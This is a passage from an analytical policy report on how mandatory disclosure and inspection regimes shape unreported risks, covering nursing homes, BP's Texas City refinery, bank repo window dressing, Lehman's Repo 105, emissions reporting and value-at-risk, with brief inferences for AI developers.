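Inspectors had a more lasting effect when they cited a specific problem. Chen and Dillender followed 14 kinds of citation and compared homes that received them with homes that did not. Some citations led to lasting improvements, but those with vaguer criteria and smaller fines had little effect. Chen and Dillender found limited evidence of any effect on aspects of care that were not cited. This is probably the best recent evidence against crowding out in nursing homes, because the penalty falls on one item and researchers can watch the others. It also gives little support to the idea that fixing one problem improves other aspects of care.

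*Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2025) examines how nursing homes behave between inspections. Inspectors do not announce their dates, but 74% of inspections take place between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one, so a home that has just been inspected can expect several months without another visit. Homes put in less effort during those months and more as the next inspection approached. Patients were more likely to die during the months of lower effort, and the study found no sign that a change in the mix of patients explained it.

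Gandhi and colleagues then modeled how homes decide how much effort to make. They estimate that the threat of inspection saves about 850 lives a year, and that making the timing unpredictable would save about 100 more without more inspections. Regulators would have only 2.6% less information about quality in an average week.

This skew is over time rather than between types of harm. The home neglects the same residents it looked after carefully a few months earlier because no check is due soon.

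The ratings can still help families choose between homes, even though a rating probably makes every home look better than it is on an ordinary day. Chen and Dillender compared patients who happened to live closer to a highly rated home with patients who lived closer to a poorly rated one, and estimated that staying in the better-rated home cut the chance of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5%. *Do Report Cards Predict Future Quality?* (Cornell, Grabowski and colleagues, 2019) used a similar method and also found fewer deaths, and fewer returns to hospital, among patients in better-rated homes.

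### What carries over to security and AI

Some features of nursing homes should carry over to other industries. Care and security work both take staff time, which managers can easily move from one task to another. Nurses and security specialists are also hard to hire at short notice, so a firm that faces a new duty has to rely at first on its existing staff.

Lu found that aspects of care left off the report cards got worse where they had little in common with the reported ones, but not where the two were similar. At an AI developer, protecting user data and protecting model weights both depend on controlling who can log in to the company's systems. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities has much less in common with protecting user data, so a duty to report data breaches is more likely to draw staff away from testing than from guarding the weights. This is an inference from nursing homes,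 and no one has tested it on AI developers.

Other differences make neglect more likely in security than in nursing homes. Relatives visit nursing homes, residents complain, and an inspector comes every year and can fine a home for problems that never appear in its scores. A firm that guards its trade secrets badly usually faces no such scrutiny, and its customers cannot tell. Nursing homes also lose residents if families learn that care is poor, whereas people harmed by a stolen AI model may never have been the developer's customers.

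Two differences work in the other direction. Public insurers set the price of care for most nursing home residents, so a home cannot easily raise more money to meet a new demand, while a growing technology company often can. A nursing home's scores are also always public, whereas a firm that thinks a breach is unlikely has little reason to reassign staff.

Unlike companies' computer systems, nursing homes also have no attackers, so a small drop in the attention that residents get does a correspondingly small amount of harm. Thieves look for the weakest point in a company's defences, and a security team that neglects one system may cause losses much greater than the value of the time it saved.

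## Injury rates and the prevention of major accidents

Inspectors visit a nursing home about once a year, so neglect is usually detected quickly. A refinery that neglects its pipes may run for decades before one causes a disaster, and its safety record can look excellent until then. OSHA's rules make such a disaster reportable, but firms can easily neglect to prevent it because it is rare, while the small injuries that employers log are common.

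Safety engineers distinguish personal safety from process safety. *Personal safety* covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. *Process safety* means preventing leaks, fires and explosions by keeping dangerous substances and energy contained, through sound equipment, working alarms and trained operators. The usual American measure of workplace safety is the recordable injury rate, the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in a year. Nearly all the cases it counts involve personal safety, and OSHA's version excludes deaths.

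Suppose a refinery with 1,800 workers has 18 recordable injuries a year, or 1.0 per 100 workers, and a 2% chance each year of an explosion. If neglect doubled the injuries to 36, managers would notice within the year. If neglect doubled the chance of an explosion to 4%, the refinery would still have a 96% chance of a year without one. Even 25 years without an explosion would be weak evidence of safety, because the safer refinery has a 60% chance of such a record and the more dangerous one has a 36% chance.

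Everyday injuries correspond to asset A in the two-asset example, and explosions to asset B. The law requires firms to report both, but managers get a new injury figure every month and hardly ever get one for explosions. A manager who leaves after three years has an 88% chance of seeing no explosion, even at the higher risk.

### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a processing unit after maintenance. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reported in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) that operators pumped flammable liquid into a tall tower for more than three hours without draining any. Shortly before the explosion, the liquid stood 158 feet high, but the control room display showed 7.9 feet. The tower overflowed, and its relief valves released the liquid into a vent system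 that dated from the 1950s and had no flare to burn it off safely. The liquid shot out of a stack, formed a cloud of vapour and caught fire, probably from an idling pickup truck. The explosion killed 15 contractors in and around office trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the vent system. It injured another 180 people and cost more than $1.5 billion.

The refinery's bonus plan weighted cost measures at 50% and safety at 10%. In 2003 and 2004, its only safety measure was the recordable injury rate. Managers' performance contracts also covered deaths, days off work and vehicle accidents, but not process safety.

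In July 2004 managers at BP's Texas City refinery told a visiting BP executive that their injury rate was the best ever. A ruptured pipe had caused a $30 million fire that March, and a contractor had fallen to his death in May. In September hot water and steam killed two more workers. BP nevertheless raised the site's bonus scores. Its head of refining safety later said that senior executives had considered stepping in at the refinery but did not, because injury rates had improved.

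Other figures were much worse. At the Chemical Safety Board's urging, BP appointed the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker. The table combines data from both investigations. An action item is a repair or change that a safety review or accident investigation has called for.

| Texas City refinery | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 |
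|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks of dangerous material | 399 | 493 | 607 | – |
| Process safety action items closed | 95% | – | 79% | – |
| Overdue inspections of pressure vessels | – | 548 | 696 | 7 |
| Overdue inspections of storage tanks | 58 | 9 | 342 | 35 |
| Overdue inspections of relief valves | 1,191 | 565 | 263 | 75 |

Relief valve inspections improved throughout, so BP was not neglecting everything. But the backlog of pressure vessel inspections nearly disappeared in the year of the explosion, which suggests that the refinery could have cleared it sooner.

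Managers knew before the restart that the tower's level gauge, its sight glass and a pressure valve were faulty, and did not have them repaired. In 2002, BP's engineers had proposed connecting the vent system to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option.

The same vent system had been involved in eight earlier incidents. Staff recorded five as environmental releases and entered the other three in no BP database, and BP investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents. According to a BP investigation cited by the Baker Panel, an environmental assessment had ranked releases from such systems as the site's second most important problem, but a 2003 review of the site's 80 greatest accident risks had left them out. BP's refineries had to report chemical releases within the company only if they had to report them to local agencies, usually environmental ones. Reporting rules may therefore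 have led staff to treat the releases only as pollution when they were also warnings of an explosion.

### Injury rates or cost cutting?

The strongest sign that the bonus plan mattered comes from the refinery's process safety manager, who said that staff had closed fewer action items since BP stopped counting them in the bonus formula in 2003. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this decline. But the manager's statement is one person's opinion about one site, and the refinery was also short of money at the time.

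Cost cutting is a serious alternative explanation. Capital spending at the refinery fell by 84% between 1992 and 2000, mostly under Amoco, the previous owner, and before the 2003 change in the bonus formula. BP aimed to cut costs by 25% in 1999 and ordered another 25% budget cut for 2005, though it later restored part of the money. The Chemical Safety Board lists cost cutting first among its organisational findings, but the Baker Panel could not determine whether BP had deliberately withheld funding from safety work to save money.

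The two explanations are compatible, because in the two-asset example the duty to report A takes money from B only when the budget is tight. The refinery earned more than $1 billion in 2004, so its tight budget was BP's choice. Showing crowding out would also require evidence that money or staff moved from equipment to personal safety. There is some sign of this in 2004, when managers set a goal of cutting maintenance spending by 25% and greatly expanded a programme for observing how people worked, which produced 48,000 observations. Actual maintenance spending rose by 33% over 2003 and 2004, though much of the increase went on breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns.

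BP judged all five of its American refineries mainly by injury rates, and the Baker Panel found significant weaknesses in process safety at every one. Yet in 2005 the refinery in Toledo, Ohio, recorded 99 leaks, while the three others besides Texas City recorded 17 or fewer each. The refineries may have counted leaks differently. If they did not, the reliance on injury rates cannot explain the difference in leaks, because it was common to all five. Local management or the state of the equipment probably mattered more in that case.

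Injury rates can also do harm without diverting any spending, by misleading managers about the danger. In Gordon and Loeb's model, the firm knows how vulnerable its information is, but BP's managers estimated the risk of an explosion partly from the injury rate, which gave them what the Baker Panel calls "a false sense of confidence". The panel was not surprised, because injuries were all that OSHA required companies to track. It doubted that BP was unusual.

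OSHA also used injury rates to target its inspections, focusing on workplaces where they were high, and it carried out very few full inspections of process safety. After the explosion, it found 301 wilful violations at the refinery and imposed a $21 million fine, then the largest in its history.

BP had some warning, however. After three incidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000, British regulators concluded that the company had misjudged the danger of major accidents by relying on injury figures, and BP accepted that conclusion. A 2002 study of its Texas City refinery also warned of a possible major accident.

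Incentives help explain why these warnings had so little effect. In late 2004 consultants surveyed 1,080 people at the refinery and found that workers thought managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about catastrophe. The consultants wrote that injuries counted for or against managers while they were in the job, whereas the consequences of putting off repairs might come after they had left.

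The Deepwater Horizon disaster followed a similarly good injury record. On 20 April 2010 a blowout on the drilling rig, which Transocean operated for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill. According to the national commission President Obama appointed, managers from both companies were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an accident that cost anyone a day's work.

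According to a report for BSEE, the federal agency that regulates offshore safety, rare catastrophes make up most of the risk in many offshore scenarios, so past incidents are a poor guide to future ones. The report adds that BSEE required less complete reporting of near misses and equipment reliability than other agencies did.

### Whether injury rates predict major accidents

Investigators studied Texas City and Deepwater Horizon because disasters happened there. These cases therefore cannot show how many sites with equally good injury records never had a disaster, or whether disasters were more common at sites with bad records.

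Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2008), in *Linking OII and RMP data*, tested the connection between injury rates and major accidents across American industry. They matched the occupational illness and injury (OII) records that employers sent to OSHA from 1996 to 2000 with 1,086 plants covered by the federal risk management programme (RMP). These plants hold large amounts of toxic or flammable chemicals and must report their serious chemical accidents to the Environmental Protection Agency.

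The 53 plants that reported an accident involving death, evacuation, environmental damage or at least $100,000 of property damage averaged 2.6 injuries per 100 workers a year, compared with 3.5 at the other plants. This difference is mostly due to the type of plant. Poultry processors have many injuries but hold fairly small amounts of dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants have few injuries and hold large amounts.

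After Elliott and colleagues adjusted for how much of each chemical a plant stored relative to its legal reporting threshold, the association between injury rates and chemical accidents was no longer statistically significant. Plants with more than 10 injuries per 100 workers may have had more chemical accidents that hurt people, but chance could easily explain the difference.

A low injury rate is therefore poor evidence that a plant is unlikely to explode, which supports the criticism of BP's managers. The study does not support the idea that attention to injuries makes explosions more likely. If such attention had that effect, plants with low injury rates should have had more major accidents than equally hazardous plants with high rates, and they did not clearly do so. The study also gives little support to the opposite view, popular among safety managers, that a company's skill at preventing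 falls spills over into preventing fires.

Only 53 plants were in the group with the most serious accidents, so the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. It also compares different plants over the same years, so it cannot show what happens when one plant starts to reward low injury rates. The study is not fully independent of the Texas City findings, because one of its authors, Isadore Rosenthal, sat on the Baker Panel and had earlier served on the Chemical Safety Board.

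Mines are a better test of a change in reporting rules. When mine owners had to list serious safety citations in their SEC filings, both serious and minor citations fell. But a mine inspector can cite a hazard before it injures anyone, while the injury rate reflects only hazards that have already caused injuries.

### Injuries that go unrecorded

A recorded injury rate can fall because fewer people get hurt or because workers report fewer of their injuries. If workers at the refinery with 18 injuries a year did not report three of them, its recorded rate would drop by 17% without anyone being safer. Workers have a reason to hide injuries if they stand to lose a bonus or expect blame.

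BP's own documents suggest that injuries at Texas City may have been under-reported. According to the Chemical Safety Board, the refinery's 2005 safety plan listed as a key risk that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences". Employees also told consultants that they felt blamed when they got hurt. A 2004 internal audit of BP's refining and marketing business warned that judging performance by results could lead to incidents going unreported. The Baker Panel thought the company's system probably led staff to under-report incidents and near misses at its refineries. None of these sources estimates how many injuries were missing, so the record-low injury rate of 2004 may have been largely accurate.

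The long decline in American injury rates is probably real. In Paduda's *Workers' comp claims, OSHA reportables, and why both are dropping*, a blog interview, the economist John Ruser points out that rates in the European Union fell in much the same way. Changes in American record-keeping rules cannot explain the European decline. Ruser allows that reporting may have changed during part of the period. His argument concerns national trends over decades, so a single refinery that pays bonuses for a low injury rate could still be hiding injuries.

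Under-recording can also weaken the case for crowding out. If a firm improves its rate by discouraging reports, it hasn't moved much real effort away from maintenance, just as a nursing home that sends in false figures may hardly have changed its care. The harm is mainly that managers then believe the site is safer than it is. Under-recording might also make the results of Elliott and colleagues less clear, because they had to rely on the injuries that employers recorded.

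### Counting leaks and near misses

After Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board asked the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, and the United Steelworkers union to develop a national standard for measuring process safety. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body, had begun work on common measures in 2006 and published them in December 2007. According to CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics*, these measures became the basis for the American Petroleum Institute's *Process Safety Performance Indicators for the Refining and Petrochemical Industries* (2010), usually called Recommended Practice 754, or API 754.

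The standard sorts events into four tiers, with less harmful but much more frequent events in the lower tiers. The last column of the table shows roughly where events at Texas City would have fallen if the standard had existed then.

| Tier | What it counts | Texas City example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences, such as a death, an evacuation or a large fire | The March 2005 explosion |
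| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | Some of the 607 leaks in 2004 |
| 3 | Near misses and other challenges to safety systems, such as a process going beyond its safe limits | Liquid rising above the range of the tower's level gauge |
| 4 | Whether the company keeps up its own precautions, such as inspections, repairs and training | 696 overdue inspections of pressure vessels |

The first two tiers consist of *lagging indicators*, which record failures that have already happened. The fourth consists of *leading indicators*, which are meant to reveal a growing danger before a failure occurs, and the third lies between them. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups, and in nearly half of all start-ups it stayed there for over an hour. Operators did not report this, and managers did not check the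 computer records. A company that counted such events would have had a warning during most start-ups.

Trends also become visible much sooner in counts of frequent events. If leaks occurred independently at a steady rate of 400 a year, the annual count would normally vary by about 20. The rise from 399 to 607 in two years is far too large to be chance, although better reporting could account for part of it. Explosions are too rare for their count to have revealed a trend over the same period.

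The standard also counts releases that hurt contractors and the hours that contractors work. Earlier measures generally left contractors out, according to *CSB gives petroleum institute a passing grade on safety indicators*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN. All 15 people who died at Texas City were contractors. At the 2012 hearing covered in the article, the Chemical Safety Board called the standard's tiers a useful framework. The agency's *Summary of CSB Evaluation of ANSI/API Recommended Practice 754* (Gomez, 2012) also lists shortcomings.

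Its use has spread well beyond American refineries. Chemical Processing's *Process Safety* (2017) describes its broad acceptance in the rest of the energy industry and in process industries around the world. The third edition came out in August 2021. The American Petroleum Institute surveys refining and petrochemical companies every year and has published a summary of their events from 2018 to 2022.

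The standard is widely used, but that does not show that it prevents accidents, which is much harder to establish. The industry had no common count before 2010 to compare with the later figures, and companies that join a survey may be more careful than those that do not. Reported Tier 1 events could also fall because companies learn to classify borderline cases more favourably. The best test would compare leaks and overdue inspections at early and late adopters of the standard, but there seems to be no such study.

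Individual accidents are also weak evidence of whether leaks predict major accidents. The Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) describes a later fatal fire at the Toledo refinery, which had 99 leaks in 2005. The fire is consistent with the idea that leaks are a warning, but this is only one refinery, and the fire came many years after the leaks were counted.

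API 754 is a voluntary standard rather than a disclosure rule, and it calls for public reporting of only the first two tiers. Outsiders therefore still learn mainly about releases that have already happened. At a single plant, serious releases are usually too rare to distinguish a careful operator from a lucky one. The other two tiers provide better evidence, but companies use them internally.

Publishing Tier 4 figures would give earlier warning than Tier 1 figures but would also reward companies for good paperwork. At Texas City, staff ticked off steps in the start-up procedure that they had not carried out, and the form for placing trailers near the vent system was complete, although nobody had properly analysed the danger. A company under pressure to show that no inspections are overdue could shorten the inspections or extend the deadlines. Tier 1 events are much harder to hide, because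 neighbours, hospitals and fire crews notice them.

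## Financial and emissions reporting: moving risk to where it is not counted

A refinery that extends its inspection deadlines has fewer overdue inspections, even if it inspects no more pipes. A firm can do something similar with the risk itself, moving it to a date, plant or category that its reports leave out instead of preventing or hiding it.

In the two-asset example, crowding out occurs when a firm with a fixed budget takes money away from protecting B. Moving a risk instead adds danger to B directly, so B can become less safe even if the firm spends as much on protecting it as before. Firms benefit from moving a risk when doing so costs less than preventing it and less than a bad report would cost.

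### Banks that shrink at the end of the quarter

Banks report their *leverage*, the ratio of their assets to the equity that absorbs their losses. A bank with $400 billion of assets and $20 billion of equity has a leverage of 20, and a 5% fall in the value of its assets would wipe out its equity. If the reported figure covers only the last day of the quarter, the bank can lower it by reducing its assets for that day.

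*Repurchase agreements*, or repos, are the easiest business for a dealer to shrink. The dealer sells securities for cash and agrees to buy them back soon, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. This is in effect a short loan secured on the securities, so a dealer can let it lapse on 31 March and take out a new one on 1 April.

*Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets* (Munyan, 2015) used confidential daily records to track a $1.7 trillion part of the American repo market from July 2008 to July 2014. Dealers owned by non-US banks withdrew an average of about $170 billion before each quarter-end, roughly 10% of the part studied, and returned soon afterwards. By comparison, the whole market shrank by only $76 billion during the turmoil of 2008.

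American banks' dealers showed no such pattern. Munyan attributes this mainly to reporting rules: American banks report both their average position over the quarter and their position on its last day, while the foreign banks reported only the last day. Averaging removes most of the benefit of a brief reduction. A bank that cuts its position by $50 billion for ten days of a 91-day quarter, including the last day, lowers its quarter-end figure by that amount but its average by only about $5.5 billion.

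Munyan found that the foreign banks' dealers were responsible for the dips, even when comparing dealers that borrowed from the same lender. The comparison tests whether lenders caused the dips instead, since money market funds supply much of the cash and their own investors may withdraw money at quarter-end. Dealers with higher leverage in one quarter also cut back more at the end of the next. The role of averages is less certain because, as Munyan acknowledges, regulation of foreign and American banks also differs in other ways.

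Later rule changes fit the same account. Basel III, the international bank standards that followed the financial crisis, added a limit on leverage, but countries applied it differently. American dealers' ratios reflected daily activity, while European dealers could still improve theirs by shrinking their balance sheets on the reporting day. *The Regulatory and Monetary Policy Nexus in the Repo Market* estimates that these regional differences increased European dealers' quarter-end adjustment by 80%. *Window dressing of regulatory metrics*, which uses European Central Bank data on individual deals, finds large falls in euro repo around the same dates and concludes that regulators should act.

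The effect also appears in currency prices. A company that needs dollars for a week can borrow them directly, or it can borrow euros, exchange them for dollars, and fix today the rate at which it will change them back. The two methods should cost about the same. *Deviations from Covered Interest Rate Parity* (Du, Tepper and Verdelhan, 2018) found persistent gaps between them, especially large for contracts that sit on banks' balance sheets at the end of a quarter. Dealers seem to charge extra for a contract that will be in the report. *Currency Mispricing and Dealer Balance Sheets* (Cenedese, Della Corte and Wang) found dealer-level evidence that the leverage rule causes the gaps.

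Most of the repos that left the market at quarter-end were backed by U.S. Treasuries and securities from government-linked mortgage agencies, which are among the safest assets a dealer holds. The reported ratio improved, but dealers' holdings of the assets most likely to cause large losses changed little.

Some of the harm fell on others. Munyan found that dealers sold agency bonds heavily to customers in the last days of the quarter and bought them back at the start of the next, which made that market work less well. Until September 2013, when the Federal Reserve began offering money funds another place to put their cash, the funds had about $20 billion they could not invest at each quarter-end. The leverage rules are also meant to keep banks safe every day, and a bank that meets them on only four days a year is not much safer.

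### Lehman's Repo 105

The foreign banks in Munyan's study appear to have sold their assets with no obligation to buy them back. Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that collapsed in September 2008, had agreed to buy back the assets it sold but left that obligation out of its accounts. The *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010), which the bankruptcy court commissioned, describes how the scheme worked.

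In an ordinary repo, a borrower hands over securities worth slightly more than the cash it receives. In a "Repo 105", Lehman handed over at least $105 of bonds for every $100 of cash. It argued that the larger margin allowed it to treat the deal as a sale and take the bonds off its balance sheet. It then used the cash to pay off other debts, so its reported assets and debts both fell. A few days into the new quarter, Lehman borrowed money to repay the cash with interest and took the bonds back. The bonds were usually off the balance sheet for seven to ten days.

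If a bank with $400 billion of assets and $20 billion of equity removed $50 billion of bonds from its balance sheet this way, its reported leverage would fall from 20 to 17.5. Lehman used Repo 105 to remove $38.6 billion at the end of its fourth quarter of 2007, $49.1 billion at the end of its first quarter of 2008 and $50.38 billion at the end of its second.

Lehman had used Repo 105 since about 2001, but the amounts grew after mid-2007, when market observers began to demand that investment banks reduce their leverage. In January 2008 its chief executive, Richard Fuld, ordered the firm to halve its positions in real estate and in loans to heavily indebted companies. Those assets were hard to sell without large losses, and low sale prices would have raised doubts about the value of Lehman's remaining similar assets. An internal document from February 2007 had already proposed using more Repo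 105 to avoid such sales at quarter-end "without negatively impacting our leverage ratios".

Lehman tried to use hard-to-sell assets in Repo 105, but nobody would take them, so it used easily sold securities instead. Pressure to report lower leverage therefore led Lehman, in part, to lend out its better assets for a week and keep the worse ones. The documents are unusually direct evidence of motive, but they cannot show what Lehman would have done without Repo 105. It might have sold the better securities permanently and been left with the same hard-to-sell assets.

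Investors, rating agencies, regulators and Lehman's board did not know about the practice. Lehman stated in its filings that it treated repos as borrowing. Its financial controller, Martin Kelly, warned two successive finance chiefs that the deals would damage the firm's reputation if they became public. Bart McDade, who later became chief operating officer, called Repo 105 "another drug we r on" in an email that HousingWire quoted from the examiner's report. Lehman could not find an American law firm to support its treatment of the deals as sales, so it relied on an opinion from a London firm.

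Valukas did not decide whether Lehman had broken the accounting standard, because he thought its failure to disclose the practice could make the reports misleading either way. A firm may therefore be able to satisfy every definition in a disclosure rule and still mislead its readers.

### Emissions moved between plants

A company with several sites can also move a harm from a site that must report it to one that does not have to. The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program has required most sites that emit at least 25,000 metric tons of greenhouse gases a year to report their emissions, starting with those from 2010. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures, but the program does not limit emissions.

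Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, studied power plants because government data on them go back further and include small plants that do not report to the programme. The older data were public but awkward to use, like the mine safety records before 2010. Yang and colleagues followed 2,055 plants that burn coal, oil or gas from 2004 to 2018, and used difference-in-differences to compare the carbon dioxide that reporting and non-reporting plants emitted per megawatt-hour.

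Reporting plants cut their emission rate by about 7% relative to non-reporting plants, or roughly 130 pounds per megawatt-hour. The cut was about 11 percentage points larger at plants owned by S&P 500 companies, which suggests shareholder pressure played a part.

However, Yang and colleagues found no significant fall in the average emission rate of companies that owned reporting plants, taken as a whole, and a large rise at the small, non-reporting plants that the same companies owned. The table converts their logarithmic estimates into percentages. Yang and colleagues read the two estimates for small plants directly as 56% and 25%, which understates the increases.

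| Emission rate | Statistical controls | Estimated change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting plants | County and year | −7% | −10% to −4% |
| Non-reporting plants of reporting companies | Company size, debt and plants | +74% | +11% to +174% |
| Non-reporting plants of reporting companies | Lasting differences between companies | +28% | −4% to +71% |
| All plants of reporting companies | Company size, debt and plants | +17% | −6% to +45% |
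| All plants of reporting companies | Lasting differences between companies | +7% | −7% to +24% |

Yang and colleagues repeat in the published version that the reduction "no longer holds at the firm level" and conclude that companies moved emissions between plants to keep them out of the reports.

That conclusion is too strong for the data. The two estimates for small plants use 407 observations, and one is significant only at the 10% level. Only about 7% of the 744 company-level observations come from companies with no reporting plant, so the comparison group has about 50 observations spread over nine years.

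The moved emissions also cannot be large enough to cancel the cuts. A plant that passes 25,000 tons has to start reporting, which limits how much a company can move to each small plant. The average company in the study had about four reporting plants and 1.4 others. If the reporting plants were of average size, cutting 130 pounds per megawatt-hour would save about 78,000 tons a year at each, or more than 300,000 tons in all. The small plants together could emit only about 35,000 tons without having to report. The lack of a fall at company level is more likely to reflect imprecise estimates, since a 6% cut lies within the ranges of both estimates.

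The emission rate is also an imperfect measure of whether companies moved emissions to their small plants. If a company ran its small plants more and its large ones less, the small plants would emit more in total, but not necessarily more per megawatt-hour. A higher rate means that they burned dirtier fuel or burned it less efficiently. Companies may have cleaned up the plants whose emissions people could see and let the others get worse, which would be closer to neglect than to moving emissions.

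The 7% cut may also be partly due to gas becoming cheap relative to coal during those years, since reporting plants that burned coal or oil were more likely than others to switch fuels. Yang and colleagues ask why a coal plant just above the reporting threshold would be more likely to switch than a similar one just below it. But their main estimates compare plants of every size, and large coal plants may have had more to gain from cheap gas.

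Other research on the same programme suggests that some cuts were real, but doesn't settle whether other emissions moved elsewhere. In *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, Tomar (2019) found that industrial sites reduced emissions by 7.9% after the EPA published the data, apparently because managers could compare their sites with their competitors'. Measuring emissions without publishing them seemed to have no effect. Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues found that companies under the programme reduced their carbon intensity (emissions relative to the size of the business) more than other companies did, but not their total emissions.

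The programme may soon provide a test in the other direction. The EPA (2026) has proposed to end reporting for 46 categories of emitters after the 2024 data. It also postponed the next reporting deadline until October 2026, by when it expected to have finalised the change (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*). If publicity caused the cuts, emission rates at the plants that used to report should rise relative to those at the small plants once the duty ends.

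### Losses beyond the threshold

The way a report defines a loss can also leave out the worst part of a risk. *Value-at-risk* is the loss that a bank or trader expects to exceed only with a small, stated probability. A bank with a one-day value-at-risk of $10 million at the 99% level expects to lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred, but the figure doesn't show how much more. The SEC lets companies use value-at-risk to describe their market risk to investors, and bank regulators long based capital requirements on it.

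Suppose one portfolio loses $10 million on 2% of days and another loses $500 million on 0.5% of days, and neither loses anything on other days. The 99% value-at-risk is $10 million for the first portfolio and zero for the second, even though the second's losses average $2.5 million per trading day, more than twelve times the first's.

A limit on value-at-risk gives traders a reason to leave their largest losses uninsured. Basak and Shapiro (2001) model this in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*. Their traders maximize expected utility from final wealth, subject to a limit on the probability of ending below a certain level. The limit does not specify which bad outcomes they have to insure against. Insurance against a crash is the most expensive, because everybody wants money then, so the traders insure against moderate losses and leave the crash uncovered.

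A simplified example shows why this can make the crash worse than it would be with no limit. A trader has $100 million to spend on contracts that each pay $1 in one of three outcomes: a normal market, a slump or a crash. With no limit, a moderately cautious trader (one with logarithmic utility) splits the money among the three in proportion to their probabilities. The limit allows at most a 5% chance of ending with less than $100 million.

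| Market | Probability | Price of a $1 payout | Final wealth, no limit | Final wealth, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 75% | $0.60 | $125 million | $117 million |
| Slump | 20% | $0.25 | $80 million | $100 million |
| Crash | 5% | $0.15 | $33 million | $31 million |

To meet the limit, the trader spends $25 million instead of $20 million on contracts for a slump and buys fewer of the other two kinds to pay for them. Value-at-risk at the 95% level falls from $20 million to zero, but the loss in a crash rises from $67 million to $69 million. The increase is small in this example, but the limit is meant to reduce risk. Basak and Shapiro also showed that a limit on the expected size of losses does not have this effect.

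This result is theoretical, so it shows that the incentive exists but not how many traders have acted on it. Banks usually also limit the size of individual positions. Regulators still took the weakness seriously, and the Basel Committee, which writes the international bank standards, has since replaced value-at-risk in its market risk rules with *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst cases. At the 99% level, the first portfolio has an expected shortfall of $10 million and the second $250 million.

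### Quarterly reports and long-term investment

Managers can also push harm into the future. Skipping maintenance or research lowers the costs a company reports this quarter, and the damage may not appear for years. The managers at Texas City had the same reason to put off repairs. More frequent reporting gives managers more deadlines at which cutting spending would improve the reported results.

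*Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2018) examines how reporting frequency affected investment by American companies between 1950 and 1970, as they moved from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports. Using difference-in-differences, it finds that companies invested substantially less after they began to report more often. It concludes that short-term thinking fits the evidence better than the other explanations it considers.

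More recent evidence from the United Kingdom suggests that quarterly reporting does not discourage investment. The country stopped requiring quarterly reports in 2014, and Pozen, Nallareddy and Rajgopal (2017) found no statistically significant rise in investment afterwards, according to the consultancy Stout. But fewer than 10% of companies stopped issuing the reports. If the rest carried on as before, average investment would hardly have changed even if quarterly reporting does discourage it. The introduction of the requirement in 2007 is a better test, because companies had to comply, and the study found no significant fall in investment then either.

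Both results could be right. American companies in the 1950s and 1960s were starting to publish full interim accounts for investors who had seen little like them, while British companies in 2007 could meet the new requirement with a fairly brief statement, and analysts already followed many of them closely. The question matters again because the SEC has proposed letting American companies report twice a year. *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (Knowledge at Wharton, November 2026) presents a group of Wharton professors' view that the proposal overstates the benefits of the change and understates its harms.

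### Reports that improved more than they measured

Some financial rules seem to have had the opposite effect and improved parts of a business that no report covers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting and to disclose serious weaknesses in them. This is meant to make accounts reliable, but a company cannot value its inventory reliably without knowing what is in its warehouses, and that knowledge also helps it run them.

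*Does Ineffective Internal Control over Financial Reporting Affect a Firm's Operations?* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2015) found that companies with weak inventory controls sold their stock more slowly and were more likely to write some of it off. Inventory turnover improved at companies that fixed the weakness. This is the same kind of spillover that shared login checks produce in the two-asset example, since the accountants and the warehouse use the same records. Companies that fixed their controls may also have brought in better managers at the same time, so better records may not explain all of the improvement.

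Biddle, Hilary and Verdi (2009) found in *How Does Financial Reporting Quality Relate to Investment Efficiency?* that companies with better financial reports were less likely to invest much more, or much less, than their circumstances would predict. Good reports may help lenders and shareholders spot waste and finance worthwhile projects, but well-run companies may simply be good at both reporting and investing.

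There is some evidence that emissions rules have spillovers too. Tan, Luo and Su compared countries and found that mandatory disclosure reduced companies' *Scope 3* emissions, those of their suppliers and customers, as well as the emissions from their own operations and the energy they bought. If companies were mainly moving polluting work to suppliers, Scope 3 emissions should have risen. Companies usually have to estimate these emissions, though, so the figures are much less reliable than a power plant's. *Measuring Greenhouse Gas Emissions* models how disclosure can still drive emissions to places with looser rules, even when companies have to report Scope 3.

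It is hard to say how common such improvements are. In *The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation*, Leuz and Wysocki (2016) reviewed research on financial reporting rules and concluded that causal evidence was still fairly rare and that too little was known about how the rules change what companies do. The mine safety filings, after which minor citations fell along with serious ones, are among the cases with stronger causal evidence. A mine cannot shift a loose roof to another date or owner before an inspection the way a bank can move billions of dollars of bonds overnight.

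## Which AI harms must be reported

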